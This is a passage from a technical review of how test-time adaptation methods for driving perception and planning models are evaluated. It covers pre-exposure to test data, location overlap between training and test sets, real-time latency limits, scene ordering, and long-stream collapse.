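All three then learned the task from the same 50 or 100 labelled examples and were scored on the same test. Apart from that last training, they correspond to the frozen model, held-out adaptation and pre-exposure.

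Pretraining on independent texts raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the amounts of data. Using the test texts instead changed accuracy by between −0.39 and +0.48 points. Averaged over these settings, the effect of using the test texts was positive for 12 tasks and negative for 13, and below one point for all.

Dubey also looked for an exposure effect under less favourable conditions. Two passes of pretraining instead of one made GPT-2 overfit and do worse than with no extra pretraining, but it did equally badly whether the pretraining used test texts or independent ones. Mistral 7B, a larger model that classified texts from instructions without labelled examples, also showed no exposure effect.

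The experiment also shows how easily chance can produce an apparent effect. Dubey redrew the texts for each task between 20 and 100 times, then reanalysed 500 random selections from one setting, each with only one draw per task. Of these selections, 47% would have pointed to a significant effect in one direction or the other. A driving team that adapts once on one set of fifty drives runs a similar risk of mistaking chance for an effect.

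Dubey did not test methods that train on predicted labels for the test texts, which would be the closest counterpart to self-training in a driving model. The texts were also separate items, so one could not supply information missing from another. The result is good evidence that processing unlabelled test data does not automatically inflate a score, but it provides little evidence about video, where frame 44 can help a model interpret frame 40.

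Moscovich and Rosset present the main opposing argument. They criticise the widespread belief that researchers can safely preprocess a whole dataset before dividing it for validation, as long as they don't use the answers. They trace this belief to a leading statistics textbook. Of 20 articles in *Science* that used this kind of validation over a year and a half, seven had preprocessed the whole dataset first.

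In their main example, validation makes a model look worse than it is. A program keeps only the input features that vary most across the training and validation data combined, and a linear model then learns from these. A feature is more likely to be kept if its values in the validation data happen to be unusually large. The linear model multiplies each value by an imperfectly estimated coefficient, so large values magnify its errors. In all their simulations of this procedure, the error was higher on the validation data than on new data. In the rare-category case worked through above, the error was lower on the validation data, but more noise or a larger validation set could reverse this.

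In these examples, the bias disappears as the number of samples grows if everything else stays fixed. In a simplified version of the feature-selection example, with n training samples and p candidate features, the bias grows roughly like p/n when n stays fixed and p becomes very large. Moscovich and Rosset therefore think further research is most needed where there are few samples and many dimensions. Camera images from fifty drives fit that description, but the formulas are for linear regression, so they can't predict how large the effect would be for a planner.

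### Streets that the model has already seen

A brief literature search in December 2026 found no driving study from 2025 or 2026 that directly compares pre-exposure with held-out adaptation. The evidence concerns related questions, and the largest numbers come from tests on streets the system had already seen.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) studied models that map the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around a car from its current sensor data. Researchers usually train and test these models on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, a similar dataset from six American cities. Both datasets separate training drives from test drives by time, not by place. As a result, 85.5% of the test frames in nuScenes and 41.9% of those in Argoverse 2 lie within five metres of a training frame. Lilja and colleagues split the same data again, putting training and test locations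 in different parts of the same cities. This reduced the overlap to about 1% in nuScenes and zero in Argoverse 2.

Lilja and colleagues trained and tested existing models on both the original division of the data and one with separate locations. With separate locations, the mean average precision of a model called MapTRv2 fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Another experiment suggests that memory of places explains much of the difference. When MapTRv2 trained on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its validation score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original division, but by at most 0.7 points with separate locations. Lilja and colleagues also show a model drawing road edges that no camera could see at that moment.

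The training data included labels, in the form of correct maps, for places that appeared again in the test, so this result doesn't show how much unlabelled images of those places would have raised the score. The new division also changes the streets used for training and testing, so the 46.5 points may not all be due to memory.

*Enhancing Vectorized Map Perception with Historical Rasterized Maps* (2024) comes closer to unlabelled pre-exposure. Its system, HRMapNet, adds a memory to MapTRv2. It stores the map elements it predicts at each location and uses them as extra input whenever a car returns there. On the original nuScenes split, MapTRv2 scored 61.5 without the memory and 67.2 with a memory that started empty and filled during the test. The researchers then ran the validation drives a second time, starting with the map saved from the first run, and the score rose to 72.6. They used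 no labels from these drives and changed no model weights.

The first run meets the online condition because each prediction uses only earlier frames, while the second is pre-exposure. Whether the extra 5.4 points count as a real improvement depends on the intended use. A stored map of one neighbourhood has no entries for another, so preparing the system on drives elsewhere would leave the score at about 67.2, the same as with an empty memory. All 5.4 points are therefore an exposure effect for a car in new streets, but much of the improvement could be real for a car that returns to the same streets, which is the use the researchers have in mind when they propose that vehicles share their maps.

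They also started the test with a map saved during training, which had used labelled drives from some of the same locations as the validation drives. The overall score was 83.7. At night, it was 74.8, compared with 42.6 when the memory started empty. The model was the same in both cases and only the stored map had changed, so the higher night-time score does not show that the system had become better at seeing lane markings in the dark.

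### Seen and unseen scenes in closed loop

Unlike these map experiments, *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a planner drives better. It reports results separately for scenes that the method had used and scenes that it had not. The researchers rebuilt recorded nuScenes scenes in a photorealistic simulator and let existing planners drive slightly altered versions of their own paths. The simulator rated the results on measures such as collisions and distance from the lane. From these ratings, one network learned to propose corrections to the frozen planner's path, and another learned to pick the most promising one.

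The ratings are a form of supervision, so this is not test-time adaptation as defined here. The separate results still illustrate how much of an adaptation gain can survive in new scenes. The score combines route completion with safety and comfort, out of 100:

| Planner | Seen scenes: frozen, adapted | Gain | Unseen scenes: frozen, adapted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 19.4, 66.4 | 47.0 | 22.2, 60.9 | 38.7 |
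| VAD | 31.9, 67.0 | 35.1 | 29.3, 61.2 | 31.9 |
| LTF | 46.7, 60.0 | 13.3 | 41.9, 57.0 | 15.1 |

The average gain is 31.8 points in seen scenes and 28.6 in unseen ones, or about 90% as much. We can't attribute the 3.2-point difference to exposure, because the seen scenes are in Singapore and the unseen ones in Boston, and the frozen planners' scores also differ between the two groups. For LTF, the gain was larger in the unseen scenes.

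One comparison method did much worse on new scenes. Lin and colleagues trained a separate planner directly on the simulated data instead of building on a frozen one. It scored 45.1 in the seen scenes, almost as high as the frozen LTF planner, but only 35.1 in the unseen scenes, where frozen LTF scored 41.9. Testing only on seen scenes would have made the two planners look nearly equal.

### Offline and online results side by side

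Tables that list offline and online methods together seem to offer another way to measure the benefit of advance access. Chen and colleagues compare their online method, MOS, with ST3D, an offline method that trains a lidar detector on its own pseudo-labels. The scores are average precision for cars:

| Training data → test data | Frozen | ST3D (offline) | MOS (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo → KITTI | 27.48 | 61.83 | 64.16 |
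| nuScenes → KITTI | 17.92 | 54.13 | 51.11 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 17.24 | 20.19 | 18.75 |

The offline method scores higher in two of the three cases, by 3.0 and 1.4 points. On KITTI, the online methods adapted to the validation scans as the scans arrived, and were scored on those same scans. Chen and colleagues describe offline methods such as ST3D as training for several epochs on samples collected in advance. Those samples could be the validation scans themselves (pre-exposure) or separate scans (held-out adaptation), and the offline scores would mean quite different things in each case. Even if ST3D had trained on the validation scans, its lead could come from the extra passes, the lack of a start-up period or the algorithm itself.

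*Test-Time Training on Video Streams* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) makes a cleaner comparison by using the same algorithm online and offline. The algorithm adapts an image model by hiding most of each frame and training the model to reconstruct the hidden parts. The online version trains on the current frame and a short window of earlier ones, 1.6 seconds in all, and carries its parameters forward. The offline version trains on every frame of the test video before making any prediction. The online version scored higher on both everyday videos and KITTI-STEP, a set of driving videos for semantic segmentation, even though the offline version had strictly more information.

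Wang, Sun and colleagues attribute the result to the similarity of neighbouring frames. A model trained on just the last second or two can specialise in the present scene, while one trained on the whole video must suit all of it. The experiment shows that more access to the test recording can go with a lower score, but it doesn't measure the exposure effect because it had no held-out version.

They expect the opposite when every frame suffers from the same artificial corruption. Each extra frame, from anywhere in the recording, then helps the model learn to ignore that corruption. Fang and colleagues used artificial fog at a single severity in their experiments, which is closer to this case than a real foggy drive, where the fog may thin out while the streets and traffic change. Pre-exposure may therefore look more useful in tests with artificial weather than it would on recordings of real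 weather.

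## Adaptation takes time: tests in which the data stream does not wait

Most of the online tests described so far use a waiting stream, which pauses until the model has finished adapting. A method that takes ten seconds per frame gets as many updates as one that takes ten milliseconds, and all its predictions count. Any extra computation that raises accuracy by a fraction of a point therefore improves a method's ranking, however long it takes.

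If the data stream pauses while the model adapts, the test can inflate the model's score by giving it computing time that a car would not have. Pre-exposure can also inflate the score, by giving the model frames that a car would not have yet. Switching to held-out drives removes the advantage of seeing frames early, but the model still gets the extra computing time.

Pausing the data stream while a planner adapts also biases comparisons in favor of online over offline adaptation, because only the online planner's score falls when the pauses are removed. In the invented example from the last section, online adaptation scored 72 and held-out adaptation 74. Suppose the online planner has time to adapt on only every third frame and uses its latest parameters for the rest. Its start-up period would last about 60 frames instead of 20, and its score would fall to (60 × 60 + 40 × 75) / 100 = 66.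 The held-out planner would still score 74.

### A stream with a constant speed

Alfarra and colleagues test methods on a stream that delivers batches of images at a constant rate r, which they set equal to the speed of the frozen model. They define the relative adaptation speed of a method g as

C(g) = ⌈r / R(g)⌉

where R(g) is the number of batches per second that the method can process, and the brackets mean rounding up. Despite the name, a higher C(g) means a slower method. The test runs as follows:

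1. A batch arrives.
2. If the method is free, it adapts on the batch, makes its predictions and updates the parameters. With a constant C(g), this happens on every C(g)-th batch.
3. If the method is still busy, the latest adapted model makes the predictions, without adapting on the batch.
4. The next batch arrives on schedule.

The researchers measure C(g) separately for each batch, because hardware timings vary and some methods skip the update on some inputs. If C(g) is always 1, the method adapts on every input and the result is the same as when the stream waits.

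Their 2024 results cover 15 methods published between 2017 and 2023. These are some of the error rates on ImageNet-C, where the frozen model's error was 82.0%:

| Method | C(g) | Error, stream waits | Error, stream does not wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated normalisation statistics | 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| EATA | 3 | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| Tent | 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| SHOT | 3 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| SAR | 8 | 56.2% | 63.4% |
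| DDA | 810 | 64.4% | 82.0% |

All the images had the most severe level of corruption, so the errors are higher than those quoted earlier for ImageNet-C as a whole. EATA and SAR are refinements of Tent that ignore images with unreliable predictions. EATA identifies these images quickly, from the prediction alone, while SAR needs additional gradient calculations. DDA cleans each image with a diffusion model, which is so slow that the unadapted classifier handles almost the whole stream.

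SAR's error was 3.7 points lower than SHOT's when the stream waited, but 4.3 points higher when it didn't. The order also depended on the stream's speed. Among five methods, SAR ranked second and SHOT last when the stream ran at an eighth of the frozen model's speed or less, while SHOT ranked second and SAR fourth at half the model's speed or more.

SHOT did slightly better with fewer updates, and sometimes skipping updates helps a lot. When all the corruptions followed one another without a reset, Tent's average error was 84.6% if the stream waited and 65.6% if it didn't. Alfarra and colleagues suspect that methods such as Tent overfit to the first corruptions in the sequence, and that missing some of the batches reduces this overfitting.

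The result closest to driving is for RoTTA, a method for streams in which similar images follow one another, as in video. It adapts on a varied sample of past images kept in memory. On small photographs, its error was 26.5% when the stream waited for it to adapt and 49.0% when it didn't, compared with 43.5% for the frozen model. When RoTTA falls behind the stream, it stores fewer and less varied images, which also makes each update less useful.

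In the main test, some version of the model makes a prediction for every batch, which requires running two models at the same time. Alfarra and colleagues also tried a stricter version with one model, in which batches that arrive while it is busy get random predictions. Tent's error rose to 87.0% and SAR's to 92.6%, both worse than no adaptation. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics still gave an error of 66.7%, because it adds almost no time.

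### Hard deadlines, fading value and fixed budgets

Sreeram and colleagues built *Tempora* partly in response to this protocol, which they criticise on four points:

- The stream's speed depends on the model's own speed, whereas a camera's frame rate is fixed. They measure time in milliseconds instead.
- The fallback model hides the periods when the adapting model is unavailable, and the test treats running it in parallel as free.
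- Rounding up means that small savings often count for nothing. If batches arrive every 100 ms, a method that takes 101 ms misses as many as one that takes 200 ms.
- A method that finishes just after a batch arrives must sit idle until the next one.

Three kinds of time limit replace the single test. Under a hard deadline, batches arrive at fixed intervals and the system loses any it can't process in time. With fading value, the next batch arrives when the system has answered the last one, but late answers count for less. With a fixed budget, the method may use a set total of extra time for adaptation, after which its parameters stay fixed.

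Hard deadlines are the closest match to a car's camera. Sreeram and colleagues use one model and add a buffer that holds the newest batch until the next arrives. They call the resulting score discrete utility:

U = (1/N) × Σ accuracy on each served batch = α × a_served

N is the number of batches in the stream. Availability, α, is the share of them that the system processes, and a_served is its average accuracy on those. Lost batches score zero. With a₀ for the accuracy of the frozen model, which serves every batch, adaptation pays off only if

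a_served > a₀ / α

### The same frames under both protocols

Suppose frames arrive every 100 ms, and inference with adaptation takes 150 ms. The frozen model keeps up with the stream.

| Frame | Arrives at | Alfarra and colleagues | Sreeram and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | Adapts | Served from 0 to 150 ms |
| 2 | 100 ms | Latest adapted model predicts | Waits 50 ms, served from 150 to 300 ms |
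| 3 | 200 ms | Adapts | Lost when frame 4 replaces it |
| 4 | 300 ms | Latest adapted model predicts | Served from 300 to 450 ms |
| 5 | 400 ms | Adapts | Waits 50 ms, served from 450 to 600 ms |
| 6 | 500 ms | Latest adapted model predicts | Lost when frame 7 replaces it |

Under the first protocol, C(g) is 150/100 rounded up, or 2, so the method adapts on every second frame and every frame gets a prediction. Under the second, the system predicts on only two frames out of three, and its accuracy on those must be 1.5 times the frozen model's to match the frozen model's accuracy over all frames.

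If the frozen model is right on 60% of frames and the adapted one on 75%, the first protocol gives adaptation a score close to 75%, since the fallback model is only slightly out of date. The second gives 2/3 × 75% = 50%, so adaptation looks harmful. If the frozen model's accuracy were above 66.7%, no adapted model could match it under the second protocol, because even a perfect one would score only 66.7%.

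Scoring a lost frame as zero is reasonable for a classifier, which has no output for an image it never processed, but too harsh for a planner. The plan from the previous frame covers several more seconds, so the car can follow it for another 100 ms, travelling 1.4 metres at 50 km/h. How much the loss affects driving depends on whether something new appeared in that frame. A planner's break-even point is therefore below 1.5 times the frozen score, and only a test that lets the car continue on its old plan can measure it.

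### How the rankings change

Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods on ImageNet-C with an RTX 4080 desktop graphics card. Inference with the frozen model took about 39 ms per batch. Combining 16 time limits with 15 types of corruption gave 240 comparisons. When the data stream waited for each method, CMF, an entropy method that also pulls the parameters back towards the original model, was the most accurate on 10 of the 15 corruptions. Under time limits, it lost 211 of the 240 comparisons and did worse than the frozen model in 79.

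Averaged over all the corruptions, the hard-deadline results were:

| Method | Availability, full load | Accuracy on served batches | Utility, full load | Utility, quarter load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% | 31.7% |
| ETA | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| CMF | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% | 48.9% |

Batches arrive every 39.9 ms at full load, about as fast as the frozen model can process them, and every 159.6 ms at quarter load. AdaBN re-estimates normalisation statistics, and ETA is a version of EATA that needs no training data. At full load, CMF would need 72.5% accuracy (18.2 / 0.251) to match the frozen model.

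AdaBN depends on the buffer because it takes 41.1 ms per batch, just over the interval. Without the buffer, it would serve only 50.1% of the batches, and its utility would fall from 30.8% to 15.9%, below the frozen model's.

The gradient-based methods produce a prediction only 1.2 ms later than the frozen model does. Almost all their extra time comes afterward, when the update occupies the processor for another 56 to 154 ms.

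To account for answers that lose value gradually with delay, Sreeram and colleagues multiply accuracy by 1 / (1 + d / (T − λ)). Here λ is the frozen model's normal response time, d is the delay beyond λ, and T is the response time at which an answer has lost half its value. With λ at 39.9 ms and T at 50 ms, ETA's delay of about 58 ms leaves it with 15% of its accuracy.

The fixed budget resembles offline adaptation on a short warm-up recording. With one second of extra time, the six gradient-based methods adapted on 7 to 53 of the 781 batches and then stopped. Five of them fell to 0.1% accuracy on the remaining batches, no better than guessing, because their normalisation statistics came from too few images. The sixth, a variant of SHOT that uses the normalisation statistics computed during training, stayed at 32.2%.

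All these results come from single runs on unrelated photographs, so the exact ranking will not carry over to driving. The methods that need the least computation may not carry over either, since many planners use layer normalisation. NEO, a newer method, works with such models because it only subtracts a running average from the features just before the final layer. With a vision transformer, which uses layer normalisation, NEO never came first when the stream paused for adaptation, but it won 81 of 225 timed comparisons, more than any other method.

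### Update times on driving hardware

Papers on adaptation for end-to-end driving report times that look short but were measured on data-centre processors. Fang and colleagues ran their method, P²-TTA, on A800 GPUs. It takes one gradient step per frame on about 30,000 normalisation parameters, out of UniAD's 132 million parameters. It then plans again from the previous frame's input and keeps the update only if the new plan better matches how the car moved. Sima and colleagues timed variants of Centaur on an A100, and their figures include the gradient calculation.

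| Study | Model | Processor | Planning alone | Added by adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | CoIRL-AD | A800 | – | 8.0 ms |
| Fang and colleagues | UniAD | A800 | – | 47.2 ms |
| Sima and colleagues | TransFuser | A100 | 103.1 ms | 50.7 ms |
| Sima and colleagues | Hydra-MDP | A100 | 243.9 ms | 68.6 ms |

The last two rows are for a close relative of Centaur that groups candidate paths by their predicted scores rather than by direction, as Centaur does. P²-TTA averaged 19.9 ms over six models.

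An extra 47 ms takes up less than a tenth of the interval between frames at two frames per second, but almost half at ten, not counting the time the planner itself needs. Average latency is also a poor guide to whether each frame meets its deadline. For DiffusionDrive, another of the six models, P²-TTA took 16.4 ms on average with a standard deviation of 18.4 ms, so some frames must have taken much longer than the mean.

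In-vehicle processors are slower. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports 5.3 trillion operations per second for the Jetson AGX Orin, a common in-vehicle computer, and 35.6 trillion for an RTX 3090 desktop card. If UniAD's update slowed by the same ratio, 6.7, it would take 316 ms. This is only an illustration, because an A800 is a different processor from an RTX 3090 and speed does not scale exactly with operations per second.

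A small model can adapt in real time on such hardware. Bhardwaj, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Fully Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving*, ran a lane detector on a Jetson Orin and updated its batch-normalisation layers after every image. With the smaller of two networks and the full 60 watts of power, inference and update together met a deadline of 33.3 ms, or 30 frames per second. The larger network needed a deadline of 55.5 ms. They compared this approach with an offline method that trains for ten epochs on unlabelled target images and labelled simulated ones, with each epoch taking more than an hour on the same computer. The offline method's best accuracy averaged 92.9% over three benchmarks, compared with 92.2% for the real-time method, so the time limit reduced accuracy very little on this task.

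Many of the large driving models of 2026 have no time to spare even without adaptation. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of five models on a vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds. With the vehicle's usual software running, median response times ranged from 0.98 to 4.53 seconds, and three of the five models missed the deadline. Display tools and camera compression used most of the computer's processor time. For three of the models, times measured on one computer did not hold on another with the same GPU. In *Trailblazer-F* (2026), two other models took 1.7 and 5.1 seconds per plan on an Orin, and a faster way of generating the plans reduced these times to 0.9 and 3.7 seconds.

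### Faster chips and parallel updates

Faster chips may solve part of the problem. A car's cameras keep the same frame rate, so a faster chip leaves more time to process each frame. A faster chip changes little in Alfarra and colleagues' test, because there the stream speeds up along with the frozen model. At quarter load in the *Tempora* results, CMF recovered nearly all of the accuracy it has when the stream waits, and the rank correlation between timed and untimed results rose from −0.19 to 0.97. A planner that uses only a quarter of the available time could have time to adapt. But the response times above suggest that developers have so far used extra computing power for larger models.

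Another way to reduce the delay is to update in parallel. Centaur stores the gradients from recent frames and applies their average before planning, so a second processor can calculate new gradients while the first one plans. Sima and colleagues say this would leave only a minimal delay, but the times in the table come from running the two steps in sequence. An advantage of this design is that the reported scores already reflect the use of older gradients, provided that each calculation finishes before the next frame.

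The second processor still costs money and uses power, and the system needs memory for a second copy of the parameters it is changing. If both jobs share one GPU, they compete for it, and planning slows down. The updates also arrive late. Suppose frames arrive at two per second, an update takes 1.5 seconds, and the car enters a tunnel at frame 40. The first parameters that reflect the tunnel are ready at frame 43. This delay is harmless in fog that lasts an hour, but it could use up much of the benefit in a short tunnel.

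A system can also save time by adapting less often. Sima and colleagues cut the average time for the Hydra-MDP variant from 312.5 to 279.6 ms by updating only on frames where the planner was uncertain, which lowered the PDM score by half a point. *When to Adapt* (2026) describes a walking robot that uses an Orin to assign a class to every pixel and adapts by loading and merging stored sets of weights. Adapting on every frame cut its processing speed from 2.6 to 1.1 frames per second with the large model at full power. With a detector that triggered adaptation only when the surroundings changed, the robot adapted 12 times in 2,735 frames. This added 7 seconds in total, compared with 25 minutes for adapting on every frame. But each adaptation took more than half a second and came just as conditions changed, when a car would most need to process every frame.

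Developers can also move the updates off the vehicle. In *AdaptAV* (2026), a small test vehicle with an Orin uploads video to the cloud, where a larger detector labels it and an A100 retrains the vehicle's model. This frees the vehicle's processor from training, but Bhardwaj and colleagues object that the connection may fail, owners may not want to share their data, and conditions may have changed again by the time the new model arrives. A model that arrives after the vehicle has left the recorded street has in effect undergone held-out adaptation, so whether it helps depends on how closely the next stretch of road resembles the last.

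## Changing conditions, the order of scenes and long drives

Even if every update were instantaneous, an online method's results would still depend on the order of the frames. On a real drive, neighbouring frames look alike, and similar objects appear in runs, such as lorries on a motorway and then pedestrians in a town. Fog lifts and comes back. Each update starts from the parameters left by the previous one, so an early mistake can affect all the later updates.

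### Motorway statistics in a town

In a simplified example, one signal inside a planner's image network responds to upright shapes. Over all the training roads, it has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The layer after batch normalisation reports a pedestrian if the normalised signal exceeds 1.5. A house front produces a signal of 3.0 before normalisation, and a pedestrian produces 4.0.

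An empty motorway has few upright shapes, so there the signal has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. In a town the figures are 3.0 and 1.0. A method that re-estimates the statistics from recent frames uses different values depending on where the car has just been:

| Statistics in use | House front, normalised | Pedestrian, normalised | Result in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.0 | 2.0 | Both correct |
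| Motorway | 4.0 | 6.0 | House front reported as a pedestrian |
| Town | 0.0 | 1.0 | Pedestrian missed |

The frozen model is right about both objects. The adapted model first brakes for house fronts and later overlooks people. Only the content of the scenes has changed, not the weather or the camera, but the method corrects for this change as it would for fog.

Many methods keep a running average that moves a tenth of the way towards each new frame's mean and variance. After k frames in the town, the running mean is 3 − 2 × 0.9^k and the running variance is 1 − 0.75 × 0.9^k. If the layer updates before each prediction, the network mistakes house fronts for pedestrians in the first five frames, gets the next ten right and misses pedestrians from the sixteenth frame on. At two frames per second, the sixteenth frame comes about eight seconds into the town.

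Shuffling the frames hides the problem. A shuffled batch with equal numbers of motorway and town frames has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.27. The house front then comes out at 0.78 and the pedestrian at 1.57, both correct. Offline adaptation on the whole drive also hides the problem if half the drive is on the motorway, because it produces the same statistics.

### Driving data in its natural order

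Sójka, Cygert and colleagues, in *AR-TTA*, tested existing methods on two driving sequences without resetting the model between conditions. Both tests are image classification. CLAD-C contains real images with natural changes in weather, light and traffic. The researchers trained a model on the first sequence and let it adapt through five more, which alternate between night and day. For SHIFT-C, they trained on simulated images of clear days and tested on 14 combinations of weather and time of day, from a cloudy day to a foggy night. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

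| Method | CLAD-C, day | CLAD-C, night | CLAD-C, all | SHIFT-C, first condition | SHIFT-C, last condition | SHIFT-C, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 86.2 | 73.1 | 81.7 | 97.6 | 90.0 | 93.4 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 71.1 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 90.2 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| Tent | 71.4 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 89.6 | 77.6 | 82.7 |
| CoTTA | 71.1 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 89.7 | 64.9 | 78.6 |
| AR-TTA | 86.4 | 75.3 | 82.6 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 93.7 |

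CoTTA trains the model on pseudo-labels from a second copy, whose weights are a running average of the model's own. CoTTA and the other existing methods all did worse overall than the frozen model on both sequences, although they beat it on artificially corrupted photographs. Most of the drop in performance on CLAD-C occurred during the day, when the frozen model already performed well.

The method in the second row computes new statistics for each batch and keeps nothing from earlier batches, so accumulated errors can't explain its 11-point drop on CLAD-C. The drop fits the motorway example, in which a small batch of similar images misrepresents the conditions. Accumulated errors are visible on SHIFT-C, where Tent starts 0.6 points behind the re-estimated statistics and finishes 6.4 behind, while CoTTA's deficit grows from 0.5 to 19.1 points. The last conditions are also harder, which may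 account for part of the growth.

AR-TTA, the researchers' own method, blends the training statistics with those of the current batch, as Schneider and colleagues did, but it raises the batch's weight, β, when the batch's statistics differ sharply from those used just before. With β at 0.1, motorway frames would shift the mean in the example only to 1.9, and the network would classify both objects correctly. But a weight that small would correct only a tenth of a shift caused by fog, and the difference in statistics does not show whether fog or a new street caused it.

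Nearly all of AR-TTA's advantage over the other methods on CLAD-C comes from this blending. Self-training with an averaged copy reached 70.6%, and blending raised that to 82.2%. AR-TTA also replays stored training images, which added 0.4 points when mixed with the new images and nothing when used unmixed. The frozen model already scored 81.7%, so AR-TTA mostly avoided making the model worse.

Planners often process one frame at a time, which makes the statistics even less reliable. Liao, Qi and colleagues tested this in *Improving Batch Normalization with Test-Time Adaptation for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (AAAI 2026). They used BEVFormer, which detects objects in 3D from several cameras, and nuScenes-C, a version of nuScenes with artificial disturbances. In low light, the detection score was 0.321 out of 1 for the frozen model, 0.207 with Tent and 0.077 with AdaBN, which re-estimates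 the statistics. In fog, the scores were 0.480, 0.332 and 0.133.

The result depends on the detector. With Sparse4D, Tent raised the score under motion blur from 0.356 to 0.391, while AdaBN lowered it to 0.163. Liao and colleagues' remedy is to learn a separate blending weight for each layer, starting from almost zero. On BEVFormer, this raised the low-light score to 0.367 and left the fog score almost unchanged at 0.482. In excessive brightness, which had lowered the score only a little, the method still did slightly worse than no adaptation, at 0.484 against 0.491.

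Runs of one class do less harm in some tests. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, compared mixed and class-ordered streams of corrupted ImageNet photographs. ETA, the filtered version of Tent, scored 43.6% on both. This result may not carry over to driving detectors, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and a driving detector may have only ten.

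### Collapse over long streams

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) define collapse as accuracy falling below the frozen model's. To look for it, they built streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual sequence of ImageNet corruptions. One corruption fades out as the next fades in, and they chose the severities to hold the frozen model's accuracy near 34%, 17% or 2%. Without that control, a drop in accuracy might only mean that the images had become harder.

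On the shorter sequence, ETA reached 43.8% accuracy, against 18.0% for the frozen model, but on the long stream of medium difficulty it fell to 1.1%, against 17.3%. Tent collapsed to 3.9% even on the easiest stream. Of the earlier methods that update parameters by gradients, only EATA, which penalises movement away from the original weights, stayed above the frozen model at all three levels of difficulty. When the researchers replaced the network with a vision transformer, EATA also fell below the frozen model at the medium level, with 38.5% against 42.0%.

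Even EATA's success with the first network is uncertain. On the hardest streams, Press and colleagues measured 8.7%. Lim and colleagues used the same type of network with their own reimplementation and measured 0.8%, which is below the frozen model.

Recording 7.5 million images at two frames per second would take 43 days, while a nuScenes scene lasts 20 seconds. The comparison is loose, because similar frames may cause a decline much sooner than unrelated photographs. But a test that resets the model to its original parameters before each short scene can't detect a decline that takes hours.

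Entropy minimisation has no natural stopping point, since the model can always become more confident. Press and colleagues found that the adapted weights kept growing throughout a run. The growth became rapid only after accuracy had collapsed, so a developer could not use it as a warning.

Some repeated streams do not lead to collapse. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) ran three methods through 256 batches of small photographs, cycling through six corruptions without a reset. None of the methods declined steadily, and Tent improved from 74.4% to 76.4% when Gaussian noise returned after 160 other batches. However, this stream was much shorter than those in *RDumb*.

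When Lim and colleagues repeated four corruptions 20 times, ETA improved from 30.6% on the first round to 35.8% on the last. With four types of image from a dataset with only 109 classes, it declined from 41.2% to 34.2%. They suspect that predictions become lopsided more easily when there are fewer classes. If they are right, this would be a problem for driving, where there are usually few classes.

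A lidar experiment shows how much the length of a test can matter. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, in *D3CTTA*, a paper from CVPR 2025, adapted a model that assigns a class to each point in a laser scan. It had learned from simulated scans, and they tested it on real ones with three artificial disturbances, including fog, repeated in three rounds. The scores measure overlap with the correct regions, in per cent:

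| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 25.7 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| Tent | 17.7 | 12.9 | 12.8 |
| Pseudo-labels | 28.4 | 27.7 | 24.7 |
| EATA | 29.4 | 29.0 | 28.3 |
| D3CTTA | 31.1 | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Pseudo-labels gave a gain of 2.8 points in the first round but were 0.9 points worse than no adaptation by the third, so a test that stopped after the first round would show only the gain.

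Repeated updates can also do most of their damage at the start, rather than gradually. *ContinualDrive* (2026) measures the effects of successive rounds of fine-tuning on driving planners, a different procedure from adaptation without labels. When all the parameters of the PlanTF planner were fine-tuned, 93% of the eventual drop in closed-loop score was present after the first round.

### Resets and the boundaries they assume

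A reset returns the model to its original parameters, which removes accumulated errors along with anything useful it has learned. Tests that apply one disturbance at a time usually reset the model before each one. The model therefore never has to undo its adaptation to fog before adapting to snow, and its errors can't build up from one disturbance to the next.

Such a reset also gives the method information about when conditions change. The evaluator knows where the fog recordings end and the snow recordings begin, but fog on the road thins gradually and may have no clear end. Liao and colleagues reset their blending weights to the starting values for each new condition, which requires a signal that the condition has changed. A car would need a detector to provide that signal, and the score should include the detector's mistakes.

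If a test resets the model at the start of every 20-second scene, its result supports a claim about the first 20 seconds of adaptation but is little evidence about the second hour. The reset can also make a method look worse than it would be on a long drive. In the earlier invented example, the online planner scored 60 during its first 20 frames and 75 afterwards. If each scene had 40 frames, the planner would repeat this start-up period in every scene and average 67.5. Resetting is fair if the deployed car would also reset its model, for instance whenever someone starts the car.

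Press and colleagues avoid the need for a boundary with RDumb, which resets ETA every 1,000 steps regardless of the images. It scored 49.3%, 38.9% and 9.6% on the three levels of difficulty, slightly more than EATA each time. Resetting works because ETA adapts quickly, reaching its best accuracy after about 200 steps. RDumb therefore spends about a fifth of each interval recovering, though accuracy is lowest in the first few steps after a reset.

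Press and colleagues chose the reset interval by measuring accuracy on four corruptions that they kept out of the test. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000, so resetting too often lowered accuracy more than waiting too long. The best interval could be quite different for frames from a car, which change more slowly.

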